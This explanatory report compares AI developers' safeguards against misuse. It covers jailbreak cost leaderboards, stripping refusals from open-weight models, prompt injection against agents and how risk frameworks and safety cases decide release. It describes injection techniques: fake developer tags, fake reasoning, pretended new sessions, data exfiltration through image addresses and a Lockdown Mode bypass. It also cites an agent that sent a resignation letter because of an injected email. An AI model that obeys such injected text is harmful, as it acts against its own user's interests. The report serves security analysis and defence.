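|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82%, none found | 99%, none found | 90%, none found | 100%, none found |
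| Chemical | 39%, $102 | 1%, $307 | 1%, none found | 100%, none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6%, $136 | 0%, $393 | 11%, none found | 100%, none found |
| Explosives | 0%, $164 | 0%, $316 | 8%, none found | 100%, none found |
| Cyber | 0%, $206 | 0%, $581 | 88%, none found | 100%, none found |

All four companies blocked most biology requests before the model answered, and nobody found a universal biology jailbreak for any of them. This blocking is the closest thing to a standard protection in the results. It is fairly new at SpaceXAI, since the red-teamer's combinations had included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

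Early blocking can't fully explain the differences in protection. Sol withstood the attacks in chemistry even though its system blocked only about 1% of the plain requests at that stage, so its refusals or later checks must have stopped the rest. Grok's system blocked 39% of them early and was still the cheapest to break in chemistry.

### What the comparison leaves out

Every attack in the test was fixed in advance, including the follow-up questions. The team left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues expect these attacks to matter most against the strongest models. In their prices, they also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

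The graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct or would help anyone more than what they could already find. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. That is a fair criticism of the prices, but it doesn't explain why the same attacks failed completely on two competing models.

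The Frontier Model Forum's draft severity scale would be one way to settle the point for cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak scores zero for added capability if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere, including from another model with fewer safeguards. A poorly protected model can therefore lower the severity score of jailbreaks on every other model that is no more capable, and a company could defend its own weak safeguards by pointing to a competitor's.

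### The Minimal Standard

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks, alone or combined, can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. To get there, FAR.AI recommends monitoring the model's private reasoning and internal activity, filtering requests and answers separately, training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing attacks in combination. FAR.AI presents the standard as a minimum, so a model that meets it may still be insecure.

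FAR.AI argues that developers have no excuse for failing, because every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that already has a defence in use. The evidence supports a narrow version of this claim. Every universal jailbreak in the test failed on two products then on sale. Google and SpaceXAI also resisted the attacks in biology, so both can evidently build stronger protection when they choose to. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given at the end of 2025, Davies (2025) reported that a model's general capability was only weakly related to its resistance to jailbreaks, and attributed the improvements to engineering investment.

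It is less clear whether another company could easily copy the defence. The test doesn't show which layer stopped which attack on Fable 5 or Sol, and nobody added those layers to Grok or Gemini to see whether the jailbreaks stopped working. FAR.AI says the methods have been described publicly, but that the strongest safeguards appear to have taken more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

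The standard also does not measure false refusals. All the requests in the test were harmful, so a system that refused every question about chemistry would have passed in that field. Fable 5 rejected every plain request before answering, and Anthropic had accepted many false refusals in biology and cyber to make it that strict. A developer who meets the standard in the same way will also refuse some requests from honest users. A version 2.0 could measure how often this happens by including harmless requests.

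### Other tests give other rankings

F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) describes a separate security ranking in which Fable 5 also entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) also shows wide differences between developers. On HarmBench, a test built from harmful requests, GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 and Grok 4 scored 0.40. The averages over all five tests hide most of this difference, ranging only from 0.84 to 0.98, because every model did well on the other four.

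The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, collects such scores for its AI Safety Index, in which reviewers grade companies on their overall safety practices. A company could therefore get a good grade for its published policies and still sell a model that is easy to jailbreak.

The ranking of models changes more when attackers hold a conversation and adapt to the answers. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports tests of 15 closed models by the networking company Cisco. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was the most resistant, failing in about 8% of multi-turn attacks, even though it had done relatively badly against single prompts. Anthropic's models had the best results on single prompts but failed in 11% to 16% of multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.4 failed in nearly 25%, Gemini 3 Pro in 73% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 88%.

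Turning on Grok's reasoning mode roughly halved its figure, but reasoning isn't a dependable safeguard. In *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, turning reasoning on lowered a jailbreak's success rate from 99% to 24% on Kimi K2.5 but raised it from 92% to 99% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researcher had reported the attack to all the affected developers. Some fixed it, while others later released new models that were still vulnerable.

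A patient human attacker may get past the safeguards of all the leading companies. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, secretly tried to get plans for violent attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, all four services refused at first or took other protective steps, but all gave usable information within 12 hours of testing. The GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, although the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience.

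The GAO tests don't support a ranking of the companies because the investigators gave different scenarios to different chatbots and ran too few trials, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. They also tested older models than FAR.AI did. OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and reported more refusals and safer answers, but nobody else has verified this.

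### What disappears when a developer publishes the weights

These comparisons between companies all concern hosted models, which run on computers the developer controls. Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and retrain the model. Most of the layers described earlier then work only if the user they are meant to restrain keeps them in place.

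| Protection | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks and bans | The developer decides who may use the model | None |
| Classifiers and activation probes | They check every exchange | They run only if the user installs them |
| Monitoring across conversations | The developer can look for patterns of misuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Refusal training | Users can try to talk their way past it | Users can remove it |
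| Dangerous material left out of the training data | The model lacks the knowledge | The model lacks it until someone adds it by retraining |

Removing refusal training has become easy. Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes* describes a free program called Heretic, which finds the directions in a model's internal activity associated with refusal and removes them. In tests by the Financial Times and the safety company Alice, Heretic did this to Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes. Its creator says people have used it to make more than 3,500 modified models, which others have downloaded 13 million times. Google called the technique a known challenge for all open models and said it evaluates its own thoroughly before launch.

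Often an attacker doesn't need to change the weights. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports attacks on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro that worked 99.6% of the time. One of them took about 45 minutes to develop. Timm and colleagues then used a jailbroken copy of the same model to write many of the harmful requests for their leaderboard. Davies estimated that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

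Protection also differs between models from the same company. Mediafax reports that NBC News reporters got dangerous answers from OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in 97% of their tests in 2025. The same reporters failed in all 20 attempts on GPT-5, the company's main hosted model at the time.

Hosting a model doesn't by itself prevent retraining, because some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, or train them further on their own examples. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning could remove the guardrails from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, as it could from the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. But a company that hosts the model can inspect the training examples, refuse a customer or stop offering fine-tuning.

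A developer that hosts its own model can also withdraw it. In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for several weeks after the US government placed export controls on it. A developer of an open-weight model can delete the official download and publish a safer version, but existing copies keep working without any contact with the developer, and people who want the old behaviour have no reason to update.

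### Deciding to publish anyway

A developer can't rely on refusals in a published model, so it makes sense to test what the model could do after a capable attacker removes them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as possible, training it on biology problems with access to web browsing and on hacking exercises in a coding environment. OpenAI reported that the retrained model was less capable in these fields than its closed model o3, which it had rated below its "High" level of risk. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what was available in biology, but it did not advance capabilities much.

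This procedure measures something different from the jailbreak tests. NBC's 97% result shows that the refusals in gpt-oss were weak, but OpenAI's case for release was that the model was too limited to add much danger even if its refusals failed.

Open-weight models have advantages over closed ones. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and a security team can use one while responding to an attack without the risk that a classifier will block its requests. Researchers can examine the weights directly and repeat each other's experiments on a model that won't change. FAR.AI used open-weight models to help rate its harmful requests because closed models often refused.

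Whether these benefits outweigh the risk depends on how capable the model is and on what attackers can already download. If developers repeatedly compare new models with what is already available, each release can look acceptable because it is only slightly more dangerous than the best open model before it, even as the total risk keeps growing. F5 reports that the capability gap between open and closed models is narrowing, but the security gap is not.

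A worst-case test also has to account for future advances. OpenAI tested what its own staff could get out of gpt-oss with 2025 methods, but people will be able to retrain the same weights with better methods and cheaper computing for as long as copies exist.

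## Agents released with prompt injection unsolved

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it browse the web, send email or run code for its user. Companies sell agents while acknowledging that prompt injection, a class of attack, still works on them. OpenAI was already offering ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, when it published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The post compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", which leaves OpenAI's own customers at risk.

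### How text on a page becomes an instruction

When a user asks an email agent to summarise her unread messages, the program running the agent gives the model one long text containing the developer's instructions, her request and a list of tools. The model outputs a command to open the inbox. The program carries it out, adds the emails to the end of the text and runs the model again. If one email contains an instruction to forward her tax documents to a stranger, that instruction is now in the same text as her request. The model has to work out from wording and position which of the two has authority.

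Attackers can imitate the labels that developers add to mark untrusted passages, because the labels are part of the same text as the passages. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a public competition in which many attackers wrapped their orders in fake tags like those that introduce a developer's instructions. Others wrote fake reasoning so that the model would treat a harmful action as already considered and approved. Some pretended that a new session had started under different rules.

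David C compares prompt injection to what security specialists call a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. A language model can't make that check reliably, so he calls it "inherently confusable". He advises developers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the model can call.

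OpenAI demonstrated a prompt injection attack that its own attack program had found. The program put an email in a user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it read the email and sent the resignation letter instead.

### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Willison (2026) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the system send out the private data. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents the theft, but an email assistant needs them all because it works in a private inbox, reads messages from strangers and sends mail.

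The channels through which data can leave a system can be hard to spot. When a chatbot displays an image from the web, the user's device requests it from a web address. An injected instruction can make the model include private data in that address, and whoever runs the server then receives the data.

Attackers don't have to choose their victims. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If 1% of the agents that read it follow its instructions, the attacker gets data from about ten people for almost no extra work.

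The trifecta explains data theft, but an injection can do other damage. An agent that can't contact anyone outside can still delete its user's files, and the agent that resigned didn't have to leak any data to do harm.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2025

Anthropic first released Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can click buttons and fill in forms, as a research preview. Later in 2025, Anthropic compared the preview's safeguards with improved ones by testing them against an adaptive program that tried and combined many injection techniques known to work. The program made 100 attempts in each test environment.

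When Claude Sonnet 4 had no extra safeguards, 13.8% of the attacks it encountered succeeded. The original launch safeguards lowered this to 10.7%, and the improved ones lowered it to 2.0%. Anthropic reported corresponding rates of 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4% for the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The original safeguards therefore stopped fewer than a quarter of the attacks that would have worked on Sonnet 4 alone, and hardly any of those that would have worked on Opus 4.5. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* called even the remaining rate of about 1% a meaningful risk.

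OpenAI's post about Atlas gave no success rate but explained how the company looks for attacks. Its attack program generates an injection, simulates the agent reading it, and uses the agent's private reasoning to revise the injection several times before settling on a final version. Some of the attacks it found led the agent through dozens of steps, and some used strategies that neither human testers nor outsiders had reported. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company argues that because outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, its own program has a good chance of finding attacks before they do.

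The browser maker Brave warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to injections hidden in the material they read (Fortune, 2025). Brave has a commercial reason to publicise flaws in its rivals' products, but its conclusion is close to OpenAI's.

### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

Zou and colleagues ran their competition on Gray Swan's platform from 8 March to 6 April 2025. UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models from eight developers.

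The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and a policy the agent had to follow. In one, participants tried to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they saw its responses immediately and could revise their attacks.

Attackers made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or roughly 3.4%, succeeded, and every model repeatedly broke its policies. Zou and colleagues also report a success rate of 12.7%, which is higher because it counts successes per user session, and one session can include several attempts. By this measure, attackers succeeded 5.7% of the time when they wrote to the agent directly and 27.1% of the time when they hid instructions in material it read. When the goal was a forbidden action, such as an illegal purchase, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and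 36.8% for hidden instructions.

The team then picked 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. Most of the models, including two that hadn't been in the competition, failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. The results show that attacks carry over between models, and those that beat the most resistant models tended to beat the others too. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack. The results don't show how often a new attack would succeed, because the team chose attacks that had already worked.

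By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting results on this collection because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Anthropic replaced it with attacks from later Gray Swan competitions.

### The 2026 figures

Computer use, in which an agent controls a screen much as a person would, was still very vulnerable to prompt injection at the start of the year. According to VentureBeat, a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. When an adaptive attacker made 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

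The table gives Anthropic's later results, all with the models' reasoning switched on. The extra safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests were detectors that check tool output before the model acts on it. In the browser test, Anthropic used "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Model and task | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
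|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding (July) | Program trained on the same scenarios against earlier models | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use (July) | Program trained directly on the scenarios | 200 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, browser (July) | Attacks by professional red-teamers | 10 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| Fable 5.1, coding (September) | Program trained on the same scenarios against earlier models | 200 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |

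Prompt injections that rarely work on a single attempt can still succeed often when an attacker keeps trying. Without detectors, fewer than one in 100 attempts to attack Opus 5 in coding scenarios worked, but a persistent attacker could still succeed in about a third of the scenarios.

The browser result is weaker evidence than the technology news site The Decoder suggested in its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Zero successes in 129 scenarios would be unsurprising even if 2% of such scenarios were vulnerable. Anthropic called the July test adaptive, but its September card says the browser attacks in that card's tests were developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused on newer models. If the July test worked the same way, nobody had adapted the attacks to Opus 5 or to auto mode.

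Fable 5.1 came out after Opus 5 but was much worse at resisting prompt injection in coding, largely because of a safeguard against misuse by users. Anthropic sends requests that look like hacking to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which is easier to inject, so the safeguard leaves users more exposed to attack. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the Fable 5.1 coding test, and 9.77% of the attacks it handled succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked, but those requests also looked the least like hacking. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. It also reports that a stronger version of the attack program, trained for longer on the same scenarios, achieves high success rates.

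Gray Swan's benchmark allows comparison between companies, but its attacks are fixed. In September, Gray Swan ran 1,804 of them against models including Fable 5.1, with no injection detectors on the Claude models. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best rival model. For most of the others it was between 24% and 53%. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the rivals through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

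In July, with 1,130 attacks, the figure for Opus 5 was 2.0%. It later more than doubled, apparently mostly because the benchmark gained new scenarios and attacks, although Anthropic also changed which classifiers were on. These percentages are useful for ranking models on the same test, but they are a poor guide to a customer's risk.

### The protections and what they cost

Training an agent to resist prompt injection has little downside for the user when it works. But an agent that has learned to distrust every instruction in a document will be bad at tasks that require following instructions, such as installing software from its manual. Simply trusting the manual isn't safe either, because it could contain an injection.

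Detectors use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless work. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, and against products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection. Microsoft combines its Prompt Shields detector with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues defeated spotlighting, among other defences, so it makes sense only as one layer of several.

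A developer can also have the agent ask the user before it does anything important. OpenAI's agents are meant to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email, and developers who build on OpenAI's models can adjust when the agent asks. A confirmation request would have stopped the resignation letter if the user had read the request. But each request interrupts the user, and someone who has approved fifty harmless actions may not read the next request carefully. Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code, so a classifier screens the agent's actions for danger.

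Sandboxing runs the agent in an environment with restricted access to files and the internet. Developers who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can limit it to a list of approved websites, but then it can't look up documentation anywhere else.

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage without making the model harder to fool. OpenAI recommends using Atlas's agent while logged out of websites whenever a task allows it. David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. This is very safe, but it makes an assistant much less useful, because it couldn't open the user's calendar while reading an invitation.

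Some designs use the system around the model to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. David C cites Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on this approach. In a simple version, one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts information from it. Ordinary code then carries out the plan and treats the extracted information only as data. A hostile email can make that information wrong, but it can't add a bank transfer to the plan. This makes the agent less flexible, because it can't change its plan in response to what it reads. If the user asks it to book whichever hotel an email recommends, an attacker who wrote the email can still choose the hotel.

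When these protections fail, monitoring may catch the attack early. Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so David C suggests treating failed tool calls as a possible sign of an attempted attack.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced an optional setting for people such as executives and security teams. OpenAI offered it first to organisations and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting targets the last part of the trifecta, the ability to send data out. It limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off or restricts agent mode, deep research, images in answers, live connections to other services, and file downloads.

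Program code enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model's judgement. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and distort its answer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, OpenAI also warned that data could still escape through apps the user leaves enabled, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques. Willison welcomed the setting but inferred from it that ChatGPT does not, by default, provide robust protection against a determined data thief.

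The setting also works only if the software around the model has no other way to send data out. The security company Check Point had already found one in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) described a hidden internet connection from the supposedly isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. One malicious prompt could leak a user's messages and files through this connection.

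In autumn 2026, Check Point reported a way round Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can preview a web page it has written inside a sandbox that asks for the user's approval before contacting outside services. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, ChatGPT blocked direct attempts to open a pop-up window, but code in a second frame nested inside the preview could still open one outside the sandbox. An attacker could use this to steal data or show a fake login page, in the worst case without the user clicking anything.

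OpenAI fixed the flaw on its own servers after Check Point reported it. It could do so because the mistake was in ordinary software, where a programmer can find and change the faulty permission. Lockdown Mode replaces part of the prompt injection problem with bugs that can be fixed completely, though it doesn't solve prompt injection itself.

### The case for releasing agents with limits

Under David C's advice for the National Cyber Security Centre, whether an agent is justified depends on what a successful injection could do. If an agent reads public web pages while logged out, an injection might make it return a false answer, a risk that is easy to justify at today's attack success rates. An agent with access to a company's bank account might empty it, which is hard to justify even if only 1% of attacks succeed.

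Anthropic argues that its tests make attacks look easier than they are, because real attackers don't know the exact system they face and risk detection with every attempt. This is a fair point about an agent that a company has built privately, but it is weaker for a product on general sale. Before sending anything to a victim, an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on their own account, where only the developer could notice.

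OpenAI released Atlas's agent while still strengthening it, arguing that security improves when a company keeps attacking real systems and fixing what fails. It also says it learns from attacks on its users. But its own attack program found the resignation attack, so at least some of this learning doesn't require exposing customers.

The Decoder objects that OpenAI's comparison with scams shifts responsibility to users, because people can learn to recognise a scam but only the developer can repair the agent. OpenAI does ask a good deal of users in its safety advice. It advises them to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", log in to as few sites as possible and check every confirmation. Following this advice reduces the risk, but users lose much of the convenience they wanted from an agent.

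OpenAI now puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features that connect its products to the internet, and acknowledges that the industry's protections don't yet fully address the risks. Users decide whether to turn these features on. OpenAI will remove a label once it judges the protections good enough for general use.

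## How developers and the law decide what risk may remain

Deciding when to drop an "Elevated Risk" label is a small version of the judgement developers make before releasing any powerful model. They expect some attacks to succeed, so they estimate the residual risk, the risk that remains with every safeguard in place, and decide whether it is low enough to release the model.

A rough estimate of a model's risk multiplies the number of people who will try to misuse it in a year, the share who will succeed, and the harm each success will do. Resistance to jailbreaks mainly affects the share who succeed. The risk can therefore be acceptable despite weak safeguards if the model offers attackers little, which was OpenAI's case for publishing gpt-oss. It can also be too high despite strong safeguards if one success would be bad enough.

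Three companies describe the acceptable level of risk in different words, and none gives a probability. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the aim as showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, so it could accept more risk from a more useful model.

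### What the company frameworks require

All three companies require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain such thresholds.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version compared | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Trigger for stronger safeguards against misuse | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons, or the ability to automate AI research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity | A "critical capability level" in areas that include weapons and cyberattacks |
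| Evidence of robustness | A strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably and sustainably get round the safeguards | "Robust and effective" safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | A safety case covering each level the model has reached |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

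A model crosses Anthropic's lowest threshold for weapons if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. For such models, Anthropic commits to a set of protections it calls ASL-3, which includes classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This requirement is the closest thing to a robustness threshold in Anthropic's policy. But participants in a bug bounty found a universal jailbreak for those first classifiers, so a system with the same kind of weakness could apparently meet the requirement.

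Anthropic recommends that the whole industry ensure that even well-funded teams are unlikely to reliably jailbreak models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. It doesn't promise to meet this standard alone. On its own, it commits to applying protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. In explaining the 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic said it had long expected that high robustness against misuse by states would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve.

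None of Anthropic's thresholds specifically covers cyberattacks. Anthropic put strict cyber classifiers on Fable 5 anyway, but OpenAI would formally require safeguards before releasing a model with the same abilities. This requirement applies before launch for a model at the High level, and during development as well for one at the Critical level. In its framework, OpenAI also said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be sufficient.

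Astra was the first model to reach that level. In August 2026, while still assessing it, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and started preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two days before the release, OpenAI published a post that both gave Astra the critical rating and set out the safeguards that critical capabilities require. That left outsiders little time to judge the standard separately from OpenAI's conclusion that Astra met it.

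Insiders make the final decision at all three companies. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide first and then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

Anthropic has added some checks on that judgement. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and shows the full report to at least 200 employees. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports but points out that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting.

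### Whether a known jailbreak blocks a release

Under all three frameworks, a company can release a model that it knows someone has jailbroken, as long as the jailbreak doesn't undermine the company's case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's words "reliably" and "sustainably" allow the most risk to remain. A jailbreak that works once in fifty tries isn't reliable, and one that Anthropic can block within a day isn't sustainable. A universal jailbreak that kept working for weeks would seriously weaken Anthropic's case. The company thinks large numbers of people are more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft.

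OpenAI's standard, "sufficiently minimize", is vaguer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The release of GPT-5.6 supports this criticism, since OpenAI could conclude that its safeguards were sufficient even though UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing.

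A company could instead promise not to release a model while any universal jailbreak for it still works. Outsiders could more easily check whether the company had kept that promise, and such a rule would have forced OpenAI to be clearer about whether it had fixed the problems UK AISI found. But it would also reward a developer for ending its tests early, since a jailbreak that nobody has found can't block a release. The rule would work only if someone other than the developer decided how much testing was enough.

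Anthropic's requirements used to be more fixed. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model above a threshold once it put the required safeguards in place and completed a follow-up assessment. It now considers lists of required controls too rigid for future models and asks for an argument instead. An argument can take account of how a particular model will be used, but an executive who wants to launch can also accept an argument more easily than dismiss a failed test.

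### A safety case, step by step

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power call such an argument a safety case. It starts with a claim that the system is safe enough for a particular use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. Google DeepMind distinguishes a case that a model lacks a dangerous ability from a case that the model has the ability but safeguards control it. Only the second depends on resistance to jailbreaks.

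*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a case of this second kind for an imaginary developer. The goal was to turn red-teaming results into an estimate of harm that the developer could compare with a limit.

The developer first decides whom the safeguards have to stop. Clymer and colleagues chose a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. This is a demanding choice because FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is $14,200, less than half of the $30,000 limit.

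Specialists then write requests that such a person would need answered, and red-teamers try to get the answers from the protected model. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. The developer also records how many requests each red-teamer gets answered and how long this takes.

Account bans need a separate test, because red-teamers who were actually banned would spend their time opening new accounts. In the main test, the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open another account. Since the testers can't legally buy stolen identities, experts estimate how much time a criminal would save by buying them.

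The developer now has an estimate of E(r), the time an attacker spends evading safeguards to get r requests answered. If an attacker with the unprotected model could make Q useful requests a month, r requests would take r/Q months. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) months, so

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

where p is the attacker's chance of success after spending that much time. Safeguards therefore reduce risk by making attackers slower, and some attackers will give up before they succeed.

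To turn this into expected harm per year, the developer uses

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates R for a world with the protected model and for a world without it. The difference is the risk that the release adds.

Suppose 100 people a year attempt some kind of sabotage, and the safeguards triple the time they need. These figures are invented.

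| Time the attacker will spend | Attackers per year | Chance of success without the model | With the unprotected model | With the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
| 9 months | 10 | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.13 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Someone who spends three months on the protected model gets as far as someone who spends one month on the unprotected model, so both have a 1% chance of success. Releasing the protected model adds 0.57 expected successes a year, and releasing the unprotected one would add 2.67. If each success does $100 million of damage and the developer's limit is $100 million of added damage a year, the protected model is within the limit at $57 million and the unprotected one is over it at $267 million.

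In this kind of case, a known jailbreak matters to the extent that it lowers E(r). A jailbreak that takes weeks to adapt to each new question hardly changes the result. If a universal jailbreak is posted online for anyone to paste in, E(r) falls to almost nothing and the protected model becomes as dangerous as the unprotected one.

### Which inputs the developer can measure

Red-teaming can measure only some of the numbers in this calculation.

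| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Measured by red-teamers, then extrapolated |
| Time lost to account bans | Partly measured, with expert estimates for illegal methods |
| How much the unprotected model helps | Expert estimates based on capability tests |
| Chance of success without the model | Expert judgement |
| Number of attempts and how long attackers persist | Expert judgement |
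| Harm from a successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| Time needed to fix a failure | The developer's own commitment |

The experts' estimates can easily affect the result more than the measurements do. If the correct estimate in the example is 200 attempts a year rather than the experts' 100, the added damage doubles to $114 million and the model fails, even though the red-teaming results are the same. For rare catastrophes, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen, there are hardly any past cases from which to estimate the number of attempts or the chance of success.

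Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, such as that every attempt is independent and that an attacker makes the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. They recommend choosing values that overstate the risk, but warn that a developer who does this for every value will keep raising false alarms. Even so, the developer has to write down its guesses to do the calculation, so a critic can dispute the number of attempts instead of the meaning of "sufficiently".

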